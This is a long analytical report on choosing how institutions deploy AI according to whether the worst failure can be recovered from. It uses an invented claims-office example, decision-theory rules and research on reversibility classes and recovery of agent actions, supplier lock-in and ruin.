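# Choosing how to deploy AI by whether its worst failure can be recovered from

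## The choice, the terms and a worked case

Choosing for recoverability is a rule for deciding how an institution should deploy artificial intelligence. For each possible deployment, the institution asks what the worst failure would look like and whether it could get back from that failure to an acceptable state. It discards the deployments that fail this test and picks the one with the highest expected value from the rest. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. An institution that skips the test and goes by expected value alone may choose a different deployment.

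An institution deploying AI chooses a deployment architecture, which covers the tasks it hands over, the suppliers it uses, how tightly it connects the systems, and what it leaves to people. Insurers already face this choice. Allianz plans to cut as many as 1,800 jobs at Allianz Partners, its assistance and travel insurance subsidiary, as it brings in AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). The subsidiary's architecture will depend on whether the remaining staff could still do the work without AI and whether another supplier could step in, which the number of job cuts alone does not show.

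### Why the same task can fail in different ways

Two institutions can buy the same model for the same task and set it up differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with five designs for an AI agent answering the same question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, and its autonomy is the extent to which it is meant to operate without the user. The designs range from one in which the user directs every step to one in which the user only watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from how capable the agent is.

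Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second dimension, agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect. In their examples from public offices, an agent with moderate reach might create a pending case note that a caseworker can still amend. An agent with the greatest reach submits the completed filing, and reversing that takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. Requiring an official to sign off a refusal adds a check, but doesn't make a wrongful refusal easier to reverse.

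How a failure ends also depends on what the institution has kept around the system. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a study of regulated financial firms, sorts AI components by what happens when a firm loses them:

- A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is *degradable* if staff or simpler software could keep the service going, perhaps at a lower standard, without more disruption than the firm can tolerate.
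- It is *irreducible* if the firm has no workable fallback, that is, no people, process or second system to take over.

Shelby gives stylised but recognisable examples. A customer-service assistant is degradable while the firm still staffs a contact centre that can absorb the calls. A model that monitors payments is irreducible if the firm has scrapped the rules engine that the model replaced and has no other way to do the job without AI. Cutting the contact centre too far would push the assistant towards the irreducible class, even if the AI did not change.

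Recovery also depends on how soon the fault is discovered. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering promptly while the firm moves into a new group of customers, for whom its scores are increasingly wrong. Monitoring only for outages would miss this. When a model degrades silently, an institution may discover the fault only after many bad decisions, and by then it may have lost the staff who could have taken over. A second supplier offers partial protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread through every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

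### A claims office with four architectures

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. An office that settles claims can choose among four architectures.

- **A:** One supplier's AI agents settle the claims. The old staff and the old process are gone.
- **B:** AI agents do the same work, but the office keeps a second supplier qualified and the old process usable.
- **C:** AI only advises, and staff settle the claims.
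- **D:** The office does not adopt AI.

The payoffs are in millions over the planning period, measured against carrying on without AI.

| Architecture | The system is sound | A serious fault surfaces after a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | +50 | −150 |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | +35 | −20 |
| C. AI advises only | +15 | −5 |
| D. No adoption | 0 | 0 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out decision theory's standard names for the parts of such a table. A *state of nature* is a feature of the environment that, together with the chosen action, determines the outcome. The *state space* is all the states that the decision maker thinks possible, here a sound system and a faulty one. A *payoff* is the value of one action in one state. The state space contains only what Manski calls "known unknowns", so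 the *worst case* is only the most damaging outcome among the failures the institution has agreed to consider. For architecture A it is the loss of 150 million. A failure that nobody at the office thought to list has no column in the table, so it cannot affect the choice under any of the rules.

Decision theorists generally agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This principle rules out none of the claims office's four options, because their order from best to worst is A, B, C, D if the system is sound and the reverse if it is faulty.

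To calculate expected values the office needs a probability for the fault. Suppose it settles on 10%:

- A: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−150) = 30
- B: 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × (−20) = 29.5
- C: 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−5) = 13
- D: 0

Expected value narrowly favours A. If *p* is the probability of a fault, A is worth 50 − 200*p* and B is worth 35 − 55*p*. The two are equal when 145*p* = 15, or *p* is about 10.3%, and above that B is worth more. The backup in B works like insurance, costing the office 15 million if the system is sound and saving it 130 million if it is not.

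A change of about a third of a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the ranking of A and B, and most estimates of a rare fault could not be that precise. A mistake that close to the break-even point loses little expected value. At 11%, A is worth 28 million and B 28.95 million. But the gap is substantial further away. At 5%, A is worth 40 million and B 32.25 million, while at 15%, A is worth 20 million and B 26.75 million. C becomes the best choice only above about 57%, and D only above 75%.

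### Choices that nobody can take back

A's worst payoff is so low because the office has given up the means of going back. Economists represent this with an *irreversibility constraint*, an idea that grew out of work on the environment such as Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, states it for two periods. In the first period a decision maker either preserves an ecosystem (x₁ = 0) or alters it (x₁ = 1). Preserving it leaves both choices open in the second period. Altering it leaves only one:

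x₁ = 1 ⇒ x₂ = 1

Between the two periods, the decision maker learns the ecosystem's value, but too late to act on it if they have already altered the ecosystem.

In the claims office, x = 1 means that the old staff and process are gone. Only A sets x₁ to 1. If the office chose A, it would like to return to x₂ = 0 when the fault surfaces after a year, but it cannot. Under B, C and D, it still has people and a process that can settle claims.

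It is useful to distinguish decisions that people can reverse in practice from those they cannot, though a critic might object that the office could always hire people again. Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls meeting this objection in the 1970s, when some economists held that nothing is irreversible because enough technique and resources can reverse any decision. Others held that everything is irreversible because time does not run backwards. Fisher defended the distinction with the example of a dam. Engineers can dismantle it, but sediment has built up behind it, the banks may slide as the water falls, and the exposed ground differs from the original valley. Fisher also insisted that an irreversible decision may still be the right one. Irreversibility changes the balance of costs and benefits but does not remove the trade-off.

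There are many degrees between a free return and an impossible one. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) models someone who chooses between a well-known product and an unknown one, and who can exchange the unknown one later for a fee. As the fee rises, the buyer investigates more before choosing and leans towards the well-known product. If the fee is high enough, the buyer behaves much as if the choice were final. For an institution, the fee corresponds to its switching costs, meaning everything required to move to another supplier, model or way of working. The constraint on A is therefore a simplification, because the office could eventually rebuild its old process, but not in time to contain the loss.

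### Recovering and reversing

*Reversibility* is the ability to return to the state before the decision. *Recoverability* is the ability to get from a failure back to an acceptable state within stated limits on time, cost and authority. An institution can often recover from a failure even when it cannot reverse the decision that led to it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a paper on software agents, lists three demanding requirements for exact reversal. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever wants it back must already have the authority to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A claims office that has sent a wrongful refusal fails the last requirement as soon as the claimant opens the letter.

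*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes *reversible* actions, which have an exact inverse, from *compensable* ones, which have none but allow a return to an acceptable state at a cost. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is an example of compensation. An action is *irreversible* when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as when someone deletes unique data that nobody backed up. By this test, a wrongly refused claim is compensable if the office can find the claimant, reopen the claim and pay what it owes.

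Restoring the exact earlier state can also be the wrong aim. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the other person's work. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, point out that if an agent saves an approved document and later saves an edit that fails a required check, the newest copy is a bad place to resume. They define recoverability as the ability to select a permitted next action and a starting point that the evidence supports, or to hold back when the rules require it. These papers deal with single steps in software, but an institution that reopens an old process faces the same questions about what has changed since and who may decide.

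An agency can reverse a decision to automate long before it repairs the harm to claimants, as Michigan's unemployment insurance agency did. Its automated system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate that reached 93%, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state reversed its decision to automate in August 2015, when staff began investigating and deciding fraud cases again (Associated Press, 2017). The people accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. MiDAS was older technology than today's AI agents, but the same sequence of events could easily happen with them.

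### How the rules divide on the claims office

There are several alternatives to expected value and recoverability. Each row below gives one rule and the option it selects in the claims case, assuming a 10% probability of a fault where the rule needs one.

| Rule | How an institution following it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | It takes the highest probability-weighted average payoff. | A |
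| Expected value with the option to reverse priced in | It adds to each average what it is worth to be able to change course after learning more. | Needs more than the payoff table |
| Minimax regret | It takes the architecture whose largest shortfall from the best choice in any state is smallest. | B |
| Maximin | It takes the architecture whose worst payoff is best. | D |
| Early commitment | It integrates AI deeply at once, expecting early gains and experience to outweigh harms that it can correct along the way. | A |
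| Recoverability first | It takes the highest expected value among the architectures whose worst case it could recover from. | B, if it can bear a loss of 20 million but not of 150 million |

The payoff table assumes that the office keeps its architecture unless a fault appears, so valuing the option to reverse requires another number. An office that started with B could also drop its backup after a good first year and move to A, but the table doesn't include the value of that option. Part of that value is what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

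Calculation cannot settle which rule is correct. Manski argues that when no option is at least as good as the others in every state of the world, a decision maker can defend a choice as reasonable by some criterion but cannot show that it is optimal.

The recoverability rule also requires the institution to judge its *recovery tolerance*, the longest interruption and the largest loss it will accept while it recovers. The payoff table does not supply this judgement. Suppose the office could meet its time limit under every architecture, so that only the size of the loss matters. If the loss limit is at least 150 million, A passes the test and has the highest expected value. For lower limits, the rule selects B down to 20 million and C down to 5 million. Below 5 million, only D passes.

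## What makes a failure recoverable, and how to measure it

The claims office could apply the recoverability rule easily because only the size of the loss mattered. In practice it would also have to judge how long recovery would take, who could order it and how likely it would be to work. A formal definition covers all of these. A failure is *recoverable* if the institution has a plan for which

P(the plan leads to an acceptable state within time *T* at a cost of at most *K*) ≥ δ

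*T* and *K* are the institution's recovery tolerance, and δ is how sure it wants to be, for instance 90%. The plan may include only steps the institution has the authority to take. It can include help from a supplier only if the supplier's contract requires that help.

The definition resembles one from reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. A robot that learns this way may break before it has learned much. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore calls a way of exploring δ-safe if, when someone recalls the robot, a return plan would bring it home with probability at least δ.

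They also show that having a way back for every situation isn't enough if nobody knows which situation they are in. In one of their examples, two maps are equally likely, and the route home differs between them. The claims office could face the same problem. It should switch suppliers if the supplier's model is faulty, but keep the supplier and correct the data if the office's own data are faulty, and staff may not be able to tell which fault they have. The plan can include finding out, but the time this takes counts towards *T*.

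An acceptable state also has to last. In *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, De Lara (2018) judges recovery by the whole path a system follows after a disturbance, so passing briefly through an acceptable state does not count. An office that catches up by borrowing staff from another branch for three weeks and then falls behind again has not recovered.

### The worst failure sets the score

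An institution can score an architecture by taking each failure on its list, finding the plan most likely to bring recovery within the limits, and keeping the lowest of these probabilities:

score = min over failures [ max over plans P(recovery within *T* and *K*) ]

Suppose the claims office sets *T* at 90 days, *K* at 25 million and δ at 90%. Its list at first contains only the fault that surfaces after a year. Someone then proposes a second failure, in which both suppliers' models share the fault and it surfaces during a surge in claims after a storm. The whole case is invented, including the probabilities of recovery below.

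| Architecture | Fault surfaces after a year | Shared fault during a surge | Score with the first failure only | Score with both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. One supplier, old process gone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B. Second supplier, old process usable | 95% | 40% | 95% | 40% |
| C. AI advises only | 98% | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| D. No adoption | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A scores zero because its loss of 150 million is six times the limit. If the list includes only the first failure, B has the highest expected value of the architectures that pass. Adding the second failure disqualifies B, so the office must choose C, which has an expected value of 13 million, compared with 29.5 million for B.

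The second failure has this effect however unlikely it is. Suppose its probability is one in 10,000 and it would leave B with a loss of 60 million. Including it would lower B's expected value by less than 0.01 million, yet because of it, an office following the recoverability rule gives up 16.5 million of expected value. The office could instead improve B. If arranging extra staff for surges raised B's score above 90%, the office should prefer this to C as long as it cost less than 16.5 million.

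Adding a failure to the list can lower an architecture's score but never raise it. A manager who wants a particular architecture could therefore leave out failures that would lower its score, and an opponent could block almost any deployment by adding a far-fetched one. Settling the list before anyone compares architectures would help prevent both. The list should also include failures that don't involve AI. D scores 100% here only because it has no AI system to fail, but an office without AI can still run short of staff.

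### Earlier measures of keeping a way back

Planners have tried to measure this kind of flexibility for decades. In operational research, Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first commitment as the share of acceptable end options that it leaves open:

robustness of commitment *i* = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

Here n(S) is the number of acceptable options at the end of the planning period, and n(Sᵢ) is the number of those still compatible with the commitment.

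Suppose the claims office would accept four ways of working at the end of the period: agents from the first supplier, agents from a second supplier, AI that only advises, or staff without AI. Only the first stays open under A, which scores 1/4. All four stay open under B, C and D, which score 4/4. The University of Cambridge's *Robustness Analysis* adds that planners can apply the measure to several possible futures. In a future where the fault surfaces, the first supplier's agents are no longer acceptable, so A scores 0/3 and the others score 3/3.

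The ratio can be calculated without probabilities, and it shows the problem with A. But it weights every option equally and leaves out the time and cost of reaching each one. If the office listed three possible second suppliers instead of one, A's score would fall from 1/4 to 1/6 even though the office hadn't changed.

*Viability theory*, the mathematics of keeping a system within set limits, deals with time and cost more directly. *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) applies it to a lake that farm runoff can turn from clear to turbid. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the lake clear throughout the period of interest. A lake that is clear today lies outside the kernel if nobody can cut the runoff fast enough to keep it clear. An institution whose work is still going well is in a similar position if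 its only supplier is due to close before the institution can replace it.

Martin measures resilience as the inverse of the cost of restoring the lake after a disturbance. If the lake can't be restored within the period, the cost is infinite and resilience is zero. The lake's overall resilience is its lowest value across all the anticipated disturbances, a choice Martin bases on the precautionary principle. This measure has the same form as the score above. However, Martin's cost covers only the departure from the goal, such as the time people must put up with turbid water. It leaves out what managers spend on restoration, because Martin assumes they have the resources, whereas an institution would have to count both.

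Some of Martin's lakes recover once the runoff falls back to its earlier level. Others clear only when it falls well below the level that clouded them, and some never clear. Likewise, an institution might undo the step that caused a failure without ending the failure.

*Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013) measures resilience as the highest achievable probability of reaching, within a set time, a state that is likely to stay acceptable. This report's definition of recoverability adds a limit on cost and requires that the institution have the authority to act. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) defines a recoverable transition by the probability that the system returns, without considering what a manager could do. That definition is useful for describing a system, but an institution also needs to know whether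 it could bring about the return.

A third approach, from reinforcement learning, is to subtract a penalty from a software agent's reward when it does something that is hard to reverse. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several such penalties. The simplest depends on how hard it has become to reach a baseline state, such as the starting point. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states. In one small simulated world, an agent must push a box out of its way and cannot return to the starting state whichever way it pushes. Pushing the box into a corner cuts off many more states than pushing it aside, and only relative reachability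 penalizes it more.

A pass-or-fail test of recoverability has the same weakness as the first penalty, because it doesn't show how badly an architecture fails. If the limit is 25 million, an architecture that would lose 26 million fails, and so does A, which would lose 150 million. An institution should therefore also measure how far the loss exceeds the limit. Relative reachability averages over all possible states, which is feasible in a simulated world but not for a claims office.

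Krakovna and colleagues also object to fixed constraints on irreversible actions. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can never make an omelette, however valuable, because that requires breaking eggs. Recoverability partly avoids this objection because it requires only a return to an acceptable state. But it is still a constraint, so no expected gain can compensate for violating it.

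The choice of baseline also matters. In one of the simulated worlds, a customer in a sushi restaurant is about to eat a dish, and an agent that has to preserve the starting state will take it away. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive. Similarly, the claims office's payoffs are measured against carrying on without AI, so changes that would have happened anyway, such as a planned retirement, do not count against the AI.

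### Single actions: restoring and compensating

Recoverability means something different for a single action, a whole system, a supplier relationship and the people a failure harms. Research on AI agents has concentrated on single actions, where the main distinction is between restoring an earlier state and compensating for a change. In databases, compensation dates back at least to *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which proposed breaking a long operation into a sequence of smaller transactions. If the sequence cannot finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the effects of those already completed.

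Waghmare and Sufi built the distinction into five classes and applied them to 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy for an agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---:|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
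| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an accepted equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration given earlier. An audit log may provide a record of the earlier state without the authority to restore it or assurance that no outsider has seen the change. Of the 203 tools that have an effect, 115 are in R4 and 31 are in R1. These figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

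Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of 150. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for 6. Disagreement was greatest for R1, where Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to a class where recovery is harder. This is weak evidence about the true classes, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Still, an institution should be careful with claims that an action is easy to undo. Some of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

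In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file. They tried each method on four versions of the file in four scenarios, for 48 observations. When nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit, all three methods restored it. When someone else had edited it after the agent, restoring a saved snapshot erased that person's work in all eight tests. The second method restored the file only if it had not changed since the agent's edit, so it kept the later work but also left the agent's edit in place. The third method merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work if the two were in separate paragraphs, but left the file for a person to sort out if they were on the same line. In the fourth scenario, the software could not save a copy before the edit, so it withheld the edit.

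Whether an action is recoverable also depends on where it happens. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Labeling "close tab" as either recoverable or unrecoverable would be wrong in some of these cases.

Waghmare and Sufi chose the tools and scenarios deliberately and ran the recovery tests on invented local files, so the results don't show how often recovery succeeds in real use. They also didn't test recovery while someone was editing the file being restored. In a separate test, they replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a gate based on the classes would have asked for approval. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to an action, compared with 18 for a gate that only separates reading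 from writing. The entire difference came from treating web browsing as a possible data leak. A replay also can't show how much harm a gate would prevent.

Other designs differ in how they handle missing information. Waghmare and Sufi put an unrecognised action in R4. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that reverses an agent's actions after an error. If that system cannot find a way to compensate for a tool, it instead treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky for an institution concerned with its worst case, since the actions with no known remedy may do the most damage.

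The means of recovery often have to exist before the action. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database must first save its structure and contents, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. The system labels a few tools unrecoverable, such as those that send external mail or make payments. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that marks the effects it cannot reverse, so that users don't think everything has been restored.

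Blocking actions that an agent cannot undo can also lower its task scores. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1, scores a sequence by its lowest-scoring step, and blocks sequences that score below 0.80. The paper tests this gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the model that had done best there without the gate fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The scores measure completed tasks, not avoided harm, so the gate may have had benefits that they do not reflect.

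### Systems: where to resume

An institution cannot add up scores for single actions to find out whether it could recover a whole system. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the institution has a 99% chance of being able to undo each one. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of being able to undo them all, even though no single action scores below 99%. Volume also matters, because an institution that can easily reopen one wrongly refused claim might lack both the time and the money to reopen 40,000.

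Saved copies of a system help only if the institution knows which one to use. Zhang and Liu distinguish the newest *stored* checkpoint from the newest *eligible* one, meaning the newest that current evidence and rules still support. They tested this with 20 pairs of documents, each made up of an approved version and a model's rewrite that broke a requirement. Software that always restored the newest copy chose the rejected rewrite all 20 times. A model then repaired each document, and all 20 passed the final check. Checking only the finished documents would therefore not have revealed that every recovery started from the wrong version.

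Sometimes no checkpoint is fit to resume from. In further tests, Zhang and Liu let the evidence for a checkpoint expire, or left it unclear whether an earlier action had changed something outside the system. In both cases the software should stop, because trying again might, for example, repeat a payment. The software made the right decision in all 36 runs. But Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and built the test cases, so the results show that software can follow such rules, not that it can work out for itself which states to trust.

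The claims office would find this difficult because its fault surfaces only after a year. Yesterday's backup contains a year of faulty decisions, while a backup from before the fault lacks a year of genuine claims and payments. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson describe an email system they built to deal with a similar problem. It records what users do, and after a failure it returns to an earlier state, lets the operator make repairs and then replays the users' actions. It also compensates for inconsistencies that people outside the system can see. It could store days or weeks of records on a single disk, but the office would need at least a year's worth, with every claim kept as submitted so that staff could decide it again.

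### Suppliers and people outside

An institution may fully control its own systems and still depend on a supplier. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on national control over AI, lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications, moving large amounts of data, replacing identity and monitoring services, rebuilding customised models and retraining staff. A state can have full legal authority over an essential service without being able to change its provider in practice. The definition of recoverability therefore requires both the authority to act and a plan that fits within the time and cost limits.

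Tran separates two conditions that institutions could check. Evidence of a problem must reach someone with the power to order a correction, and an alternative must still be feasible technically, contractually and organisationally. The international indicators Tran examines leave both conditions largely unmeasured. An institution would need to look at its own decisions and contracts, and could learn more from testing a switch to an alternative than from an indicator.

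People outside the institution are the hardest to account for, because the institution can repair its own systems without repairing their losses. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that institutions should describe undo in terms of consequences. Restoring a local file does not withdraw a version already released, and cancelling an action does not delete data already copied. The paper also argues that those affected need a way to challenge a decision that doesn't require access to the institution's internal tools. They should be able to identify the decision, who will review it and what remedies are available.

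Whether compensation is enough also depends on who judges it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an action is compensable if the party whose ability to recover is being assessed accepts the remaining difference. In the claims case, the office or the agent acting for it decides, and the claimant has no say. The office might regard a late payment with interest as full compensation, but a claimant who lost a home in the meantime would not. An institution that includes harm to outsiders in its worst case therefore needs a separate standard for them, with its own time limit. Even if the claims office is working normally again within 90 days, a family that cannot pay its rent may not be able to wait that long.

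## The case for putting recoverability first

An institution can use a recovery score as a test that every architecture must pass, as the main basis for ranking architectures, or as a penalty subtracted from expected value. One of these uses leads the claims office to adopt no architecture.

### Three forms of the rule

The claims office has so far used the *constraint*, choosing the highest expected value among the architectures that pass. Under a *strict ranking*, it picks the most recoverable architecture and uses expected value only to break ties. Under a *penalty*, it subtracts a charge for losses beyond the tolerance:

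penalised value = expected value − λ × expected loss beyond the tolerance

The multiplier λ is how much expected value the institution would give up to avoid one unit of expected loss beyond its tolerance.

Suppose the claims office tolerates a loss of 30 million, can meet its time limit under every architecture and again puts the probability of a fault at 10%. A's loss of 150 million exceeds the tolerance by 120 million. With λ at 1, the penalty on A is 0.1 × 120 = 12 million.

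| Form | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Constraint (expected value of those that pass) | fails | 29.5 | 13 | 0 | B |
| Strict ranking (worst loss) | 150 | 20 | 5 | 0 | D |
| Penalty, λ = 1 (penalised value) | 18 | 29.5 | 13 | 0 | B |

The penalty gives the same result as the constraint here because A's lead in expected value was only 0.5 million, so any λ above about 0.04 would reverse it. If the probability of a fault were 1%, A would lead by 13.55 million and λ would have to exceed 11 to reverse it. An office that uses the penalty therefore needs a good estimate of the probability. The constraint works like a penalty with an infinite λ, so it rules out A however unlikely the fault is.

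A constraint can also apply to a running total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget", a cap on the irreversible consequences an AI agent may accumulate before a person has to authorise it again.

### Choosing without a good estimate of the fault

The office can apply the constraint with a much rougher estimate of the probability than it would need to compare expected values. Expected value favours A below 10.3% and B above it, so an office that cannot tell whether the true figure is 3% or 30% cannot choose between them by expected value. The tolerance of 30 million rules out A, and B is then the best choice at any probability up to about 57%, so under the constraint the office would choose B in either case.

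Choosing B means giving up 15 million if the system turns out to be sound. Averaged over both states, the office gives up 15 − 145*p* million, which is 13.55 million if *p* is 1% and zero at the break-even point.

The office could not soon get a better estimate from experience. To be 95% confident that the probability of a fault in one planning period was below 10.3%, it would need 28 periods in a row without a fault. Its suppliers would have replaced the model many times by then, so the early periods would be poor evidence about the current one. The office could pool its records with those of other offices, but if they all used the same model, a single fault could affect all of them.

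Recovery is easier to test because the office can rehearse it whenever it likes. It would need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that its plan works at least 90% of the time. That is almost the same number, but a drill might take a few days and a planning period takes years. The calculation optimistically assumes that the drills are independent and as hard as a real failure. Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, and a success in a quiet month is little evidence that the plan would work during a surge after a storm. Drills also test only failures that someone has thought of.

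Drills may help preserve the skills they test. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose abilities that they delegate to AI. In the model, a small improvement in the AI can push human capability past a threshold, after which it drops sharply, and removing the AI does not restore it in the same way. When the AI was highly capable, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without it, or one day in a five-day week, preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. An office should not expect the same figure from a model's results, but they suggest that the cost of B should include regular work without AI as well as the contract with a second supplier.

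Legal scholarship on precaution offers further support, though some of it supports better calculation more than a different rule. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for taking precautions against worst cases:

- People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
- Politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later.
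- Risk, where the probabilities are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

The first is a reason to calculate expected value properly. The second is a reason to bind decision makers in advance, including a manager whose bonus depends on this year's savings. Only the third is a reason to use a rule that relies less on probabilities. In a companion article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues from option value that regulators who lack this information should pay to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later.

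### Losses that end the institution

Some losses leave nobody able to recover. Suppose a loss of 150 million would close the claims office. If the office chose A every planning period, with a 10% chance of a fault each time, it would have about a 41% chance of closing within five periods.

An office that chooses by expected value can see part of this danger if it looks far enough ahead. Over a single period A is worth 30 million and B 29.5 million, so an office that calculated one period at a time would choose A. Over two periods A is worth 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 million, because a closed office earns nothing in the second, while B is worth 59 million. Over five periods the totals are about 123 million for A and 147.5 million for B.

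Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, treating ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Someone who keeps taking the same small risk of ruin indefinitely will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Each risk may look reasonable alone, but the reasoning that justifies the first also justifies the next. They also argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small probability of it.

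The first part of the argument depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the risk were 1% for the first deployment and halved with each one after that, the total chance of ruin would stay below 2% however many deployments followed. An institution that learns quickly from minor faults might therefore survive many deployments. This reasoning would not apply to an institution whose risk rises as it integrates AI more deeply.

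The second part does not apply to a single institution. Closing a claims office may badly harm its staff and claimants, but the loss is finite because other insurers can take on its customers. Taleb and colleagues confine their principle to harm that spreads through a whole system and could end in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for localised harm, and they generally leave the decision to risk everything one has to the individual. Their argument does not show that every institution must avoid closure no matter what it sacrifices to do so. It would be relevant to AI if a failure could spread from one institution to another until none was left to help the others recover.

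Repeated risks can also harm an institution without ever ruining it. Peters and Adamou (2018) give the example of a coin toss in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. Heads increases the gambler's wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. The average toss multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two tosses. After 20 tosses, the median gambler has had ten of each and has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the starting amount.

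| Rounds | Average wealth (start = 1) | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 14% |

The average rises because a few gamblers have long winning runs. Peters and Adamou call a process *ergodic* if the average over many parallel cases equals the average over time for one case, and this gamble is not ergodic. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) therefore propose judging a gamble by how fast wealth grows over time, since one gambler has no access to the others' winnings.

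Whether an institution is in the same position depends on how its losses combine. An insurer with 100 claims offices whose faults were independent would get close to the average result and could cover one office's loss from the others' gains. A lone office that lost most of its reserves would have less money to work with in every later period, and so would an insurer whose 100 offices all relied on the same faulty model.

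### Whether a utility function already covers this

Economists can reply that they have had a tool for this problem since the 1720s, when Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer proposed expected utility. A *utility function* converts money into its value to the person deciding. If the function gives each extra dollar less value than the last, losing a million matters more than gaining a million, and the difference grows as the loss approaches everything the person has. The logarithm is one such function, and *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, an earlier paper by Peters, acknowledges that its growth criterion is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's use of logarithmic utility.

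The claims office example shows how well this works. For each architecture, the table gives the certain gain, in millions, that an office with logarithmic utility would value equally, again assuming a 10% probability of a fault.

| Reserves | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 160 million | −5.1 | 28.6 |
| 1 billion | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| 10 billion | 29.8 | 29.5 |

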